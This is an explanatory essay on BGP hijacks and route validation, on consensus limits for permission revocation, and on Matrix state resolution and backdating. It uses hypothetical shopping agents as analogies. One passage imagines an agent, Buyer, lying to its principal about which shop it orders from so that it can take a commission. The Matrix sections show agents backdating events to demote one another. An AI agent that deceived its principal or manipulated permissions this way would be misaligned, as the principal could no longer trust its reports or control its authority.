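An attack in August 2026 combined a forged origin with a smaller address block. Softaculous, a software company, kept its update server at the hosting company Hetzner, inside a block of 65,536 addresses. On 28 August, a separate announcement covered 256 of those addresses, with a path that ended in NexonHost followed by Hetzner. Madory (2026), in *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, suspects that the attacker either had broken into NexonHost or was a customer exploiting its weak security. Hetzner's signed record allowed Hetzner to announce blocks as small as 256 addresses, so the false route passed validation.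 Hetzner was announcing only the large block, so there was no competing route for the smaller one.

The hijack lasted about 33 hours, with a gap of 11 hours in the middle. Softaculous's *Security Incident* (2026) estimates that while the false route was up, about 72% of 368 monitoring points would have sent traffic to the attacker. The attacker used the false route to obtain a genuine security certificate for Softaculous's websites. Let's Encrypt, which issued the certificate, tests control of a website from several places and requires a quorum of them to agree. Enough of them followed the false route to meet the quorum, so their agreement did not show that the attacker controlled the websites. The attacker then delivered a malicious update to a small number of Softaculous's customers, whose machines gave no warning because the certificate was valid.

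Madory argues that a stricter record, permitting only the block Hetzner actually announced, would have limited the false route enough to prevent the certificate from being issued. But Hetzner fought the hijack by announcing the 256 addresses itself, and the networking company Everywan points out that a stricter record would have made that announcement invalid too. Hetzner would first have had to sign a new record.

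### Signed paths

BGPsec protects the path as well as its origin. Each network signs the path together with the number of the neighbour it is sending the announcement to. The bank signs an announcement addressed to Citynet, and Citynet signs one addressed to Northnet. Hostco can't announce the path Hostco–Bank with valid signatures, because it has no announcement that the bank signed and addressed to Hostco.

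The leak would pass a signature check because Northnet did sign the path it announced to Hostco. Signatures also can't show which route traffic takes after a network has announced a path.

A larger practical problem is that networks have to accept unsigned announcements until nearly everyone signs, so Hostco could leave the signatures off. Furuness and colleagues note that most operators would consider signatures only after comparing path lengths, so a false unsigned path would beat a true signed one if it were shorter. They found that BGPsec did little in simulations of partial adoption, even when adoption was high, and that nobody had deployed it on the live internet. It also requires a lot of computation.

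### Signed lists of providers

With Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), a network signs a list of its providers and publishes it in the RPKI. Other networks use these lists to check whether a path makes commercial sense. A sensible path climbs from customer to provider, may cross once between peers at the top, and then descends from provider to customer. When a network receives a path from one of its own customers, every earlier step must have gone from customer to provider.

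Suppose Bank lists Citynet, Citynet lists Northnet, and Northnet declares that it has no providers. Southnet can test the paths it receives from its customer Hostco:

- Hostco–Northnet–Citynet–Bank fails. The steps from Bank to Citynet and from Citynet to Northnet are climbs, but Northnet has declared that it has no providers, so the step to Hostco can't be one.
- Hostco–Bank fails because Hostco isn't on Bank's list.
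- Hostco–Citynet–Bank, which claims a link between Hostco and Citynet that doesn't exist, also fails. But if Citynet had published no list, the result would be "unknown" and Southnet would normally accept the path.

ASPA therefore catches leaks and many forged paths, but a forger can evade it by inventing a path through networks that publish no provider list. In simulations by Furuness and colleagues, once about 20% of networks used ASPA, attackers did better with these longer paths than with a simple Hostco–Bank. ASPA still reduces the damage, because extra length makes a path less attractive. It would have helped less against the August hijack. If Hetzner had published a provider list, NexonHost's own provider could have checked it and caught the step from Hetzner to NexonHost. But the attacker could have avoided this by inserting a real provider of Hetzner's that had published no list.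 The longer path would not have weakened the hijack, because routers choose a more specific address block whatever the length of its path.

Customers of a lying network are also poorly protected. If Hostco had a customer, it could announce the false path Hostco–Bank to that customer. A path from a provider may include one link between peers, and the lists don't include a network's peers, so the customer couldn't tell that Hostco and Bank aren't peers. Furuness and colleagues propose adding peers and customers to the lists.

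A forger can also leave itself out of the path. If Hostco sends Southnet the path Citynet–Bank, the origin is right and Citynet is on Bank's list, so both checks pass. To catch the forgery, Southnet has to compare the first number in the path with the number of the network that sent it, Hostco. BGP's original specification makes this comparison optional, and Furuness and colleagues found it off by default in two of four common router products. The ASPA draft requires the comparison, except at certain exchange points.

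*Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs* (Herdes, Walters and Zhang, 2026) examines hijacks from April 2026 that used invented paths. One path implied that an unused network belonging to Orange, the French telecoms company, was buying its connection from internet providers in Mexico. The traffic went to a network in Chicago and never reached Mexico.

A simpler check works for accidental leaks. Northnet marks the route it gives Hostco to show that Hostco may pass it only to its own customers. If Southnet receives the marked route from its customer Hostco, it treats the route as a leak and drops it. Furuness and colleagues showed that this stops accidental leaks just as well as ASPA, but someone leaking on purpose can delete the mark.

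Neither defence is widespread yet. ASPA was still a draft standard in August 2026, when Cloudflare (2026) released a public tool for testing paths against the published lists. Signed origins have spread further, and the security company Curator attributes a fall in hijacks to them. In the third quarter of 2026, 38.2% fewer networks committed hijacks than a year before, while only 6.4% fewer leaked routes, according to Curator figures reported in CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026).

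### When honesty pays

Networks would need fewer checks if lying didn't pay. Levin and colleagues treat BGP as a game in which each network cares only about the path its own traffic takes. Even then, lying can help. In their example, M has no direct link to the destination D and must go through A. The preferences are:

- A would rather go through B than use its direct link to D.
- B would rather use the path M–D, if it existed, than its own direct link.
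- M wants A to use its direct link, so that M's own path is M–A–D and avoids B.

If every network announces its real paths, B routes directly to D, A routes through B, and M is left with M–A–B–D. But if M falsely announces a direct path to D, B switches to M. This makes A's path through B longer, so A routes directly to D instead, and M gets the path it prefers, M–A–D.

The lie fails if B can verify that the path M announced is available to M. Levin and colleagues prove more generally that if there is no dispute wheel and every network can verify its neighbours' paths, no network can get a better path by departing from BGP while the others follow it. The result also covers other tricks, such as hiding a path or pretending to have different preferences. A colluding group also can't improve one member's path without making another member's worse.

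The proof is by contradiction. If M's manipulation gains it a path it could not have had before, some network on that path must have changed its route. That network preferred its old route, so it must have lost it because another network further along the old route also changed. There are only finitely many networks, so following these changes eventually leads back to one already visited. The preferences along the way then form a dispute wheel, which the theorem's conditions rule out.

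The finding that verification is enough to keep networks honest depends heavily on the assumption that they care only about their outgoing traffic. But many networks earn money from the traffic they carry for others. *Rationality and Traffic Attraction* (Goldberg, Halevi and colleagues, 2008) adds this incentive to the model and finds that verification is no longer enough.

In one of their examples, M can reach D directly or through N, and it prefers to go through N. Its customer C prefers M's direct path first, C's own link to D second, and the path through M and N last. If M values the path through N at 10, the direct path at 1 and C's traffic at 100, the outcomes are as follows.

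| M announces | M uses | C sends its traffic | Value to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| M–N–D | M–N–D | directly to D | 10 |
| M–D | M–D | through M | 101 |
| M–D | M–N–D | through M | 110 |

M does best by announcing the direct path and using the other. Verification doesn't catch this because D did offer M the direct path, and C can check only that the path was available, not that M uses it. If C's traffic were worth nothing to M, the lie would earn 10, the same as honesty, which is why it did no harm in the model of Levin and colleagues.

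Goldberg and colleagues found further conditions that would restore honesty. When a network cares only about whose traffic it attracts, and not about the route by which it arrives, verification is enough if neighbours also agree on which paths are better and don't withhold a better path while announcing a worse one. In the example, suppose C agreed with M that the path through N is better than M's direct path. If C preferred M's direct path to its own link, it would also prefer the path through N to its own link, so M could attract C's traffic honestly. If C preferred its own link to the path through N, it would also prefer that link to M's direct path, so the lie would not attract C's traffic.

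The paper calls such restrictions quite unrealistic. C may want a short path because it fears delays, while M may choose N because it is nearby. The conditions are even stricter when networks also care about the route by which traffic arrives. The positive results also assume that a network gains nothing from attracting traffic if it has no path to the destination. This assumption excludes many hijackers, who may want the traffic only to read it or to impersonate the recipient.

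C could instead measure where its packets go. M might treat test packets better than ordinary ones, so C would have to make the two indistinguishable. Goldberg and colleagues note that this usually takes more resources as traffic grows, and that tracing a path securely requires the help of every network on it.

### Agents with different owners

Alice's agents are more like BGP's networks than OSPF's routers, because Planner's company has no reason to publish a list of everyone it works with. BGP has connected competing companies for over three decades without requiring such lists, so agents can probably cooperate without a shared map or a common policy. They could still run into dispute wheels. If three purchasing agents each preferred to hand a job to the next, as long as the next did the work itself, they could keep reassigning it forever.

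Agents can use similar checks. Alice's signed grant to Planner resembles a signed record of who may originate an address block, and raises the same question of how much to allow. If Planner needs $200 and Alice signs for $500, the extra $300 would mainly benefit a thief. But if she signs for only $200, Planner can't make an urgent $300 payment until she signs again. Planner's grant to Buyer should name Buyer, as a BGPsec signature names the next network, so that Finder can't present the grant as its own. Planner could also publish a signed list of the agents that may act for it, which would let the Bank agent reject a chain that runs from Planner to Finder.

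All of these checks concern permission. Suppose Buyer tells Planner that it orders from a shop with free returns, then orders from a cheaper shop that gives Buyer a commission. Like M, Buyer really could have done what it said, in this case by using the shop with free returns. Every signature is valid and the payment is within its limit. To catch every such lie, Planner would have to compare the receipt for each purchase with what Buyer promised.

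## Why revoking a permission needs agreement and granting does not

Routers can disagree briefly after a change without serious harm. East and West, the two copies of the Bank agent, can do the same when a permission is granted, but not when it is withdrawn. Suppose Alice gives Planner permission to spend $500 and East learns of it a minute before West. West may turn Planner away for that minute, which only delays Planner. Now suppose Alice withdraws the permission and West learns of it first. West refuses a payment, so Planner goes to East, which pays because it hasn't yet learned of the withdrawal.

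*The Synchronization Power (Consensus Number) of Access-Control Objects* (Frey, Gestin and Raynal, 2023) expresses this difference as two theorems about shared lists. An AllowList holds the permissions that managers have granted, and a DenyList holds those they have withdrawn. The computers that use an AllowList never have to agree on anything. With a DenyList, only the computers that check it must reach agreement.

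### Two lists and one extra rule

Both lists offer the same three operations:

- APPEND(x) adds the entry x to the list. Only designated managers may use it.
- PROVE(x) checks x against the list. On an AllowList it succeeds if x is there, and on a DenyList it succeeds if x is not there. Only designated verifiers may use it, and each success goes into a shared record with the verifier's name.
- READ() returns that record.

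In Alice's case, Alice is the manager, East and West are the verifiers, and x stands for Planner's permission. A copy of the Bank agent runs PROVE(x) before it pays, and READ shows Alice which copies have approved the permission.

On either list, some checks may still give the old answer after an APPEND, as long as they eventually give the new one. The two theorems differ only because the DenyList has an extra rule, which Frey and colleagues call anti-flickering. Once one PROVE(x) has failed because of a withdrawal, every later PROVE(x) must fail too, whichever verifier runs it. If West has refused Planner, for example, East may not approve Planner afterwards.

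### Consensus numbers

The theorems use a measure that the computer scientist Maurice Herlihy introduced in 1991. Suppose several processes, or running programs, share a memory and have to reach consensus on one of the values they propose. Any of them may crash at any time, so each must be able to decide without waiting for the others.

Even two processes can't do this if they can only read and write the memory. Say East writes its proposal, then looks for West's and finds it. East can't tell whether West looked before or after East wrote. If West looked before, it saw only its own proposal and has already settled on it, so East should choose West's. If West looked after, it also found both proposals and can't tell when East looked. If each then chose the other's proposal, they would disagree. Herlihy proved that every other scheme using only reads and writes fails too.

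Two processes can agree if they also share a box with one ball in it. Each process writes its proposal where the other can read it, then reaches into the box. The process that gets the ball decides on its own proposal. The other finds the box empty, which means the first process has the ball, so it decides on that process's proposal. This fails with three processes, because an empty box doesn't show which of the other two took the ball.

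The box therefore has consensus number 2. An object's consensus number is the largest number of processes that can always reach consensus using ordinary memory and any number of copies of the object. Ordinary memory has consensus number 1, since a single process trivially agrees with itself. Some objects work for any number of processes, so their consensus number is infinite. No one can use objects with consensus number n to build an object with a higher number that works for more than n processes.

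Frey and colleagues proved that an AllowList has consensus number 1, while a DenyList with k verifiers has consensus number k.

### The gap between checking and recording

The proof of the first result builds an AllowList from ordinary memory. Each manager writes its entries in its own slot, so no manager overwrites another's. To run PROVE(x), a verifier takes a snapshot of all the slots at a single moment, which a known algorithm can do with ordinary reads and writes. If x is there, the verifier records its success in its own slot of a second array.

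Other processes can act between the snapshot and the note. This does no harm on an AllowList because entries never leave the list. If x was there at the snapshot, it is still there when the verifier writes its note.

On a DenyList, the same gap can let an approval follow a refusal. Suppose East takes a snapshot, finds no withdrawal and pauses before writing its note. Alice appends her withdrawal, and West runs PROVE(x) and fails. East then resumes and records a success. Checking again just before writing would leave another gap after the second check.

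This rules out only one way of building a DenyList. To rule out all the others, Frey and colleagues showed that k processes with a DenyList can reach consensus, which ordinary memory doesn't allow. Every process is both a manager and a verifier, and each does the following:

1. It writes down its proposal.
2. It runs PROVE(0), where 0 is an entry that nobody has used yet.
3. It runs APPEND(0).
4. It repeats PROVE(0) until the check fails.
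5. It reads the record, picks one of the successful processes by a fixed rule, such as the first in alphabetical order, and decides on that process's proposal.

The anti-flickering rule ensures that no PROVE(0) can succeed once one has failed. The list of successes is therefore final before any process reads it, so every process reads the same names and makes the same choice. The list also contains at least one name, because the first process to run APPEND(0) had already run PROVE(0) while the DenyList was empty. If East and West both succeed, both choose East's proposal. If West arrives after East's APPEND has taken effect, the list contains only East, and both still choose East's proposal.

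A DenyList therefore has a consensus number of at least k. The number is also at most k, because consensus among the k verifiers is enough to build a DenyList. The verifiers put all their checks in a queue and agree, for each check in turn, on which version of the DenyList applies. The list only grows, so a later check never uses an older version than an earlier check did. If a verifier crashes halfway, the others don't have to wait for it.

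In this construction Alice's withdrawal is a simple write. The checks take more work, since East and West have to agree every time one of them runs PROVE. They have to do this even if Alice never withdraws anything, because she could.

The theorem also limits who has to agree. Planner, Buyer and the customers of other banks do not need to take part in the agreement. Sovrin, a system for digital identity documents, stores its list of revoked documents on a blockchain, which requires agreement across the whole network. Frey and colleagues point out that each check involves only the holder of a document and the party checking it, so agreement between those two would be enough.

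Alice could use a single list for granting and revoking by adding Planner to an AllowList and later removing it. But an AllowList with removal can do everything a DenyList can, because the manager can put every possible entry on it at the start and remove entries to revoke them. It therefore also has consensus number k. If several managers can remove one another's entries, as administrators in a chat room can undo each other's decisions, the managers have to agree among themselves too.

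Under the anti-flickering rule, East can still approve a few more payments after Alice's withdrawal, as long as nobody has yet refused one. In *Auditable Shared Objects*, Attiya, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2025) define a stronger "immediate" deny list, on which every check that starts after a withdrawal is complete must fail. They built it from auditable registers, which are memory cells that record each reader in the same step as the read, so nothing can happen between a check and its record. Each process has one such cell, which starts as "true". To revoke the permission, a process writes "false" in its own cell, and to check the permission, it reads all the other cells.

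With n processes that can both revoke and check, the immediate list still has consensus number n, so the stronger guarantee doesn't require agreement among more processes. A check can even take less work. In this construction the work depends only on the number of processes and resources, while in the 2023 construction it could grow with the number of operations already performed. But Attiya and colleagues know of no hardware that provides the kind of memory they use to build the auditable registers.

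### Conclusions that new information can overturn

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") explains the same asymmetry for computers that send messages instead of sharing a memory. A program is monotonic if extra input never makes it take back an output. Formally, if input T contains every item of input S, then the output P(T) contains every item of P(S). *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) explains that a program can be consistent without coordination exactly when it is monotonic. "Consistent" here means that the result doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. Hellerstein proposed the theorem in 2010, and Tom Ameloot and colleagues later proved it.

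A machine running a monotonic program can announce each conclusion as soon as it reaches it, because later input cannot invalidate that conclusion. Once all the machines have the same input, they reach the same conclusions. A machine running a non-monotonic program must first confirm that no more relevant input is coming, which it can do only by communicating with the other machines.

Hellerstein illustrates this with two searches in a graph whose arrows are spread across several machines. The first search looks for database transactions that block each other in a circle, each waiting for the next. A machine that finds such a circle can report it at once, since more arrows won't break it. The second search looks for data that a program no longer uses, meaning that no path of references reaches it. A machine that finds no path may be missing an arrow, so it has to hear from all the others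 before it deletes anything.

A permission graph gives rise to both kinds of conclusion:

| Conclusion | What could overturn it |
|---|---|
| A chain of grants leads from Alice to Buyer | nothing |
| That chain gives Buyer a limit of at least $200 | nothing |
| Alice has withdrawn her grant to Planner | nothing |
| Nobody has withdrawn a grant in the chain | a withdrawal still on its way |
| No chain of grants leads from Alice to Finder | a grant still on its way |

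Before it pays Buyer, the Bank agent needs both the first conclusion and the fourth. It can establish the first from two signed grants, which Buyer could supply. No number of signed statements can establish the fourth, because a withdrawal the Bank agent hasn't received might be the next message to arrive. The last conclusion isn't safe either, because the Bank agent may refuse Finder too early. But Finder can ask again, so the Bank agent can treat its refusal as provisional.

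Programmers sometimes avoid the problem by never deleting data. In an online shopping cart that Hellerstein describes, one set holds the items a customer has added and another holds those the customer has removed. Both sets only grow, so all the servers end up with the same two sets, whatever order the clicks arrive in. At checkout, however, a server has to subtract one set from the other, and it may not have received every removal. In an improved version, the customer's browser sends a list of all its earlier clicks with the checkout request, and the server waits until it has them all.

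The Bank agent could keep a set of grants and a set of withdrawals in the same way, with payment corresponding to checkout. The browser can supply a complete list at checkout because every click came from it. But Buyer didn't write Alice's withdrawals and has a reason to leave one out. Only Alice can vouch that a list of her withdrawals is complete, so she or her phone would have to confirm the list before every payment.

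The original theorem concerns programs with one correct output for each input. Hellerstein's (2026) Complete CALM result extends it to any specification of what a system may output, including those that allow several outputs for the same input. Suppose East receives a request from Planner for $400 and West receives one from Buyer for $200, and Alice's $500 allows either payment but not both. The new test is whether answers that are allowed on partial information can always be combined into one allowed answer once the information is complete. Here they can't, so whoever pays first makes a commitment, meaning they rule out an outcome that was still allowed.

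The extension shifts the question from whether a system needs coordination to which commitments it has to make and who may make them. If only one participant may make a given commitment, it can do so without consulting the others. The bank could let only East decide about Alice's account and have West forward requests to it. The order in which requests and withdrawals reached East would then be the official order. But nobody could pay from Alice's account while East was down, which is what the bank wanted to avoid by running two copies. Hellerstein also proves that if a specification fails the test, no system can keep giving all the allowed answers on both sides of a broken connection and be sure of reconciling them later.

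### Two agents and one $500 budget

A shared budget creates this problem even if Alice never withdraws a permission, because spending a dollar uses up the permission to spend it. A list of spent coins is a kind of DenyList. Frey and colleagues use this link to rederive an earlier result about digital money.

That result comes from Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2019), in *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency*. Bitcoin and many of its successors use consensus to put all payments in one order, so that nobody can spend the same money twice. Guerraoui and colleagues proved that consensus is unnecessary if every account has a single owner. A system of such accounts has consensus number 1. If up to k processes can spend from the same account, the system has consensus number k.

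The reason is again the gap between checking and recording. A sole owner adds up the payments into and out of the account, checks that the balance covers a new payment, and then records that payment. Others can only pay money in during the gap, so the balance is still sufficient. A second process that can also spend from the account may empty it before the owner records the payment.

The proof that an account's k spenders can use it to reach consensus relies on the remaining balance to identify the winner. Suppose three spenders, numbered 1 to 3, share an account with $6. Each writes down its proposal, and then spender 1 tries to withdraw $5, spender 2 tries $4 and spender 3 tries $3. Any two of these amounts add up to at least $7, so only the first attempt succeeds. It leaves $1, $2 or $3 in the account, which is the winner's number. The losers can read the balance to learn whose proposal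 to adopt, whereas losers who found the box empty couldn't tell who had won. In general, the account starts with 2k dollars, and spender p tries to withdraw 2k − p.

If Planner and Buyer can each sign payments from Alice's $500, they have to agree on the order of their payments, but the owners of other accounts don't have to take part. If they can only send requests and the Bank agent makes the payments, only East and West have to agree, however many agents Alice appoints. Delegating the power to sign can therefore make an account harder to manage. Frey and colleagues cite a study showing that the consensus number of a common type of Ethereum token changes as owners authorise others to spend from their accounts.

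Alice could avoid the need for agreement by splitting the budget into two accounts, $300 for Planner and $200 for Buyer, so that each account has only one spender. But then Planner couldn't use whatever Buyer left unspent.

A sole owner can still cheat by equivocation, which means sending conflicting messages to different participants. For example, the owner could tell East that $200 is going to one shop and tell West that the same $200 is going to another. Guerraoui and colleagues therefore use secure broadcast, a protocol in which all honest participants accept the same messages from each sender in the same order. Every payment has a sequence number, so if Buyer signs two payments with the same number, the honest participants all accept the same one or neither.

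Secure broadcast is easier to achieve than consensus because it doesn't have to deliver messages from dishonest senders. It also doesn't have to order payments by different owners, except that an account must receive money before its owner can spend it. In a preliminary test with up to 100 processes, the broadcast-based system handled 1.5 to 6 times as many payments as one based on consensus, and payments took as little as half the time. For shared accounts, Guerraoui and colleagues add a consensus protocol among each account's spenders. If too many of them are dishonest, payments from that account may stop, but other accounts keep working.

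### Limits of the theorems, and permissions that expire

Consensus numbers are defined for processes that share a memory and fail only by crashing, whereas banks and agents send each other messages and some of them lie. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers have no direct equivalent in networks, but use them to work out which participants have to agree. A designer can then choose a protocol for those participants that tolerates lying. No protocol among verifiers helps if the verifier that holds the money is dishonest, since it can pay without checking anything.

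The model also fixes the set of verifiers in advance. This suits a bank with two copies of one agent. But if a thousand shops accepted Planner's permission directly, all thousand would be verifiers, and a new shop would have to join the group before it could check anything.

Permissions that expire get around the theorems. Alice signs a permission that lasts ten minutes and that she can't withdraw early, then signs a new one when it runs out. To revoke the permission, she stops renewing it. No later message can overturn "Planner may spend until 12:10", so East and West can each check it using the signature and a clock, without consulting each other.

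Expiry can do what the theorems rule out because the theorems assume that processes have no common clock. But expiry is only as reliable as the clocks. If East's clock runs two minutes slow, East will accept the permission for two minutes after West has begun to refuse it, and the flickering will return during that time.

Alice also has to wait up to ten minutes for a revocation to take effect, and an agent can spend a lot in that time. She can shorten the delay by signing more often, but one-minute permissions take 1,440 signatures a day instead of 144, and an honest Planner has to stop work whenever Alice's phone loses its connection for more than a minute. She could also limit the damage by capping each permission at $50, if Planner's purchases are small enough.

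Even then, expiry only takes the place of revoking the permission. Within the ten minutes, Planner could still ask East and West for $50 each at the same moment. To avoid paying twice, East and West would need to agree or leave the decision to one of them.

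## How Matrix chat rooms keep permissions without a central server

Matrix is an open protocol for group chat. Anyone can run a Matrix server, and no server is in charge of the others. Each server in a conversation receives the same signed permission changes and computes from them who may do what, as OSPF routers compute routes from flooded reports. Matrix also lets administrators take permissions away. By the theorem on deny lists, servers have to agree with one another for a refusal to stay in force. Matrix servers don't do this, so a member whom an administrator has removed can sometimes reappear.

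The French public sector, the German healthcare system, the United Nations and NATO all use Matrix, according to *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* (Jacob, Stuber and Hartenstein, 2026). One of the largest servers, matrix.org, exchanges messages with more than 40,000 others.

### Rooms, events and power levels

Matrix conversations take place in rooms, and every server with a member in a room keeps its own copy of the room's history. Suppose Alice creates a room to discuss her shopping with Planner, Buyer and Finder, each with an account on its own company's server.

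Everything that happens in the room is an event, which the sender's server signs. Message events carry the chat. State events record lasting facts, such as the room's name, who may join, or whether Finder is a member. A new state event replaces the previous one about the same thing, and the latest state events make up the room's state.

Permissions depend on power levels, which are whole numbers. A single state event lists the levels of particular users, a default level for everyone else, and the level required for each kind of action. *Room Version 12*, the part of the Matrix specification with the newest rules, lets a user remove a member only if the user's level is high enough for removals and higher than the member's. Users can't raise anyone above their own level, and they can't change the listed level of another user whose level is equal to or higher than theirs.

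Each event also refers to two sets of earlier events by their hashes, which are short codes computed from an event's contents. Its predecessors are the most recent events that the sender's server had. Its authorising events show why the sender is allowed to send it. If Buyer removes Finder, for example, the authorising events include Buyer's membership and the power levels in force. Changing an old event would change its hash and break the link from every event that refers to it.

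The predecessor links turn the history into a graph. If Planner and Buyer each send an event before receiving the other's, both events link to the same predecessor and the graph splits into two branches. These events are concurrent, meaning that no chain of links leads from one to the other. When a server that has received both sends the next event, it lists both as predecessors, which rejoins the branches.

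A server that receives an event first checks the signature and the hash. As Dougal (2025), in *Improving the security of the federation protocol*, explains, it then checks the sender's permission three times:

1. It checks the event against its own list of authorising events. This is quick and stops, for example, strangers who try to enter an invitation-only room.
2. It checks the event against the room's state just before it, as computed from the predecessors. This catches a sender who has left its own demotion off the list.
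3. It checks the event against the room's current state.

If an event fails only the third check, the server hides it from users and doesn't name it as a predecessor of new events. But if a later, acceptable event names it as a predecessor, the server has to take the failed event into account.

### Merging two branches

Events arrive in a different order at each Matrix server, so servers can't apply them in the order they arrive. Instead, they compute the state at the tip of each branch and merge the results with an algorithm called state resolution.

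The server first separates the entries on which all branches agree from those in dispute. To the disputed events it adds others that it needs in order to judge them. These are authorising events that belong to the history of some branches but not all, and any events that lie between two disputed ones on a chain of authorisation. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It picks out the power events, which are those that might take away someone's ability to do something, such as removals, bans and changes to power levels. It also takes any disputed events that these depend on. It sorts them so that each event comes after the ones that authorise it. Where this leaves a choice, the sender with the higher power level goes first, then the event with the earlier timestamp, then the one with the lower identifier, which is its hash.
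2. Starting from an empty state, it goes through the list and applies each event whose sender has permission under the state built so far. It ignores the others. If the state doesn't yet contain an entry needed for a check, the server uses the one that the event itself names.
3. It sorts the remaining events, such as a change of the room's name. It traces the power levels it has just settled back through earlier versions, and puts events that rely on older versions first. Timestamps and identifiers again break ties.
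4. It goes through this second list in the same way as the first.
5. It restores the entries on which all branches agreed.

Servers apply power events first so that a removal takes effect before anything the removed person did at the same time. In one of Dougal's examples, a moderator renames the room while an administrator removes the moderator. Every server applies the removal first, so the new name disappears.

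### Two administrators demote each other

The rules forbid an administrator from lowering the listed power level of someone at the same level, but an administrator can get around this. Suppose Alice's room gives every member a default level of 100, and requires level 100 to change power levels and level 50 to remove a member.

At 12:00:00 Planner changes the default to 0 and lists itself at 100, which demotes Buyer and Finder. At 12:00:05 Buyer, which has not yet received this change, also sets the default to 0 and lists itself at 100. Both events are valid because each changes only the default and the sender's own entry. On Buyer's server, Buyer now appears to outrank everyone but Alice, and it removes Finder from the room.

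When the branches meet, the power levels and Finder's membership are in dispute. Planner and Buyer both had level 100 when they sent their changes, so the timestamps decide the order:

| Event, in sorted order | Sender's level at that point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finder joins (the day before) | 100 | applied |
| Planner lowers the default | 100 | applied |
| Buyer lowers the default | 0 | ignored |
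| Buyer removes Finder | 0 | ignored |

Every server that has these events gets the same result, because the sorting uses only their contents. Until they all have the events, servers may get different results. This can last a while in a quiet room, because a server detects missing events mainly when new events refer to them. *MSC4370*, a proposed addition to the protocol, would let servers request each other's latest events.

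The result may surprise people in the room. Users on Buyer's server saw Finder leave, then see it back although nobody invited it. Buyer loses its position even though its server had accepted all of Buyer's actions. The winner depends on timestamps that the senders' own servers supply, so Buyer would have won if its server's clock had run ten seconds slow.

### Backdating

A sender can also backdate an event on purpose. Suppose Buyer receives Planner's change and then retaliates by creating an event that demotes Planner. To make the event look older than the change, Buyer names only predecessors from before its own demotion and gives the event a false timestamp of 11:59:59.

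The other servers hide the event at first because it fails the third check. Buyer then sends an ordinary chat message, which it may still do at level 0, and names the backdated event as a predecessor. The servers now have two branches to merge, and they apply Buyer's event first because it has the earlier timestamp, so Planner loses its level. Planner can respond with an event dated 11:59:58, and the room's permissions can flip back and forth for as long as both agents keep backdating events.

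Buyer can backdate an event despite the hashes, because nothing forces it to name every event it has received. The hashes do stop Buyer from naming a predecessor that doesn't exist yet, so any event the graph places after another was created later.

Dougal (2026), in *ERA*, argues that no rule based on the graph alone can solve this. The graph has the same shape whether Planner and Buyer demote each other at the same moment or Buyer demotes Planner in retaliation and backdates the demotion. A rule that makes Planner win in the second case also makes it win in the first, where Buyer may have had an equally good claim.

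Other rules for settling the duel also have weaknesses. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann has proposed that the more senior administrator should always win, but then a junior administrator could never permanently demote a senior one, because the senior one could backdate a reply. If the administrators voted on the order instead, a dishonest one could backdate the appointment of extra administrators under false names and outvote the rest (a Sybil attack).

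Excluding those who backdate doesn't work well either. An honest sender's events form a single chain, so two concurrent events from one sender reveal backdating. But if Buyer had sent nothing since the predecessors it named, its backdated event looks the same as one delayed by a slow connection. Backdating can also be innocent, since a server restored from a backup may have lost its own latest events. Dougal, who has helped run Matrix since its early days, considers permanent exclusion impractical for this reason.

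### Project Hydra

Matrix rooms sometimes jumped back to an earlier state even when no revocation explained it. People reappeared in rooms they had left, or old permissions returned. Matrix's developers call this a state reset. They began studying known cases in 2022, stopped for lack of money, and resumed at the end of 2024 in what became Project Hydra.

The project found that a malicious server could cause such resets by sending a crafted series of events. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-49090 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. The developers rated it high severity but not critical, because it exposed no messages, and they knew of no attack that had used it. They shared the fix privately with the makers of Matrix server software, who released it together on 11 August 2025. Closed networks whose operators trust one another were not at risk.

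The resets arose because servers don't have to fetch a room's whole graph. They can instead fetch the authorising events and the state that another server reports for each branch, which they can't fully verify. The old algorithm also replayed disputed events on top of the entries that all branches agreed on, so it could check an old event against newer settings. *State Res v2.1*, a guide for programmers, describes two changes, both included in the steps above. Servers now start from an empty state, and they also replay the events that lie between disputed ones. The rules for sorting events and checking permissions didn't change, so the new algorithm still doesn't prevent duels or backdating.

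A related weakness, CVE-2025-54315, was that the protocol didn't strictly guarantee that a room had only one creation event, from which all its permissions derive. A room's identifier is now the hash of its creation event, so a second creation event would belong to a different room.

During the project, the developer Timo Kösters pointed out that a room's creator could always regain control, even after giving up its powers or leaving, by backdating an event to when it was in charge. Room version 12 makes this power official by giving the creator an infinite power level, which nobody can reduce, including the creator. The creator may name additional creators, but only when creating the room. In the duel between Planner and Buyer, neither can therefore act against Alice, the room's creator, and she can set the levels again. If Alice turned against the others, they would have to move to a new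 room.

Version 12 became part of the official specification in September 2025, as Ralston announced on the project's blog. It was still the newest version listed in *Room Versions* in March 2026. A room on an older version keeps that version's rules until someone upgrades the room.

Further changes were in development during 2026. One would link all of a room's state events in a separate graph, which every server would fetch in full instead of relying on the shortcut. Dougal estimates in the slides that this would add fewer than 100 events in 99.9% of rooms. A prototype from February, *MSC4242* (kegsay, 2026), didn't yet work between servers. The abstract of *Project Hydra (phase 2+3)* (Dougal, 2026), a talk for the Matrix Conference in October, describes protections against backdating as still in development.

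*ERA* proposes one such protection, a finality arbiter, which is a participant that all sides trust. It regularly publishes a signed list of the latest events it has received. Each list closes an epoch, and servers sort events by epoch before they apply any other rule. If Planner's demotion of Buyer is already in a closed epoch, Buyer's retaliation falls into a later one, regardless of the predecessors and timestamp Buyer gives it.

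People can keep chatting while the arbiter is down, but no new events become final. A dishonest arbiter could reorder history by publishing two conflicting lists, although its signatures would prove it had done so. In Matrix, the creator's server could be the arbiter, since members already have to trust the creator. A group of servers could share the job by voting, but Dougal found that this would rarely help. A useful vote needs at least three servers, and in the roughly 213,000 rooms he examined, all with at least three privileged users, most administrators were on a single server. Dougal works for Element, which develops Matrix software.

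### What eventual agreement guarantees

Matrix belongs to a family of designs called conflict-free replicated data types. Each participant holds a copy, or replica, of the same data, changes it without asking the others, and merges the others' changes as they arrive. These designs aim for strong eventual consistency. *On Extend-Only Directed Posets and Derived Byzantine-Tolerant Replicated Data Types (Extended Version)* (Jacob and Hartenstein, 2023) defines this by three properties. A correct replica applies its own updates immediately. If one correct replica applies an update, all correct replicas eventually do. Any two correct replicas that have applied the same updates are in the same state.

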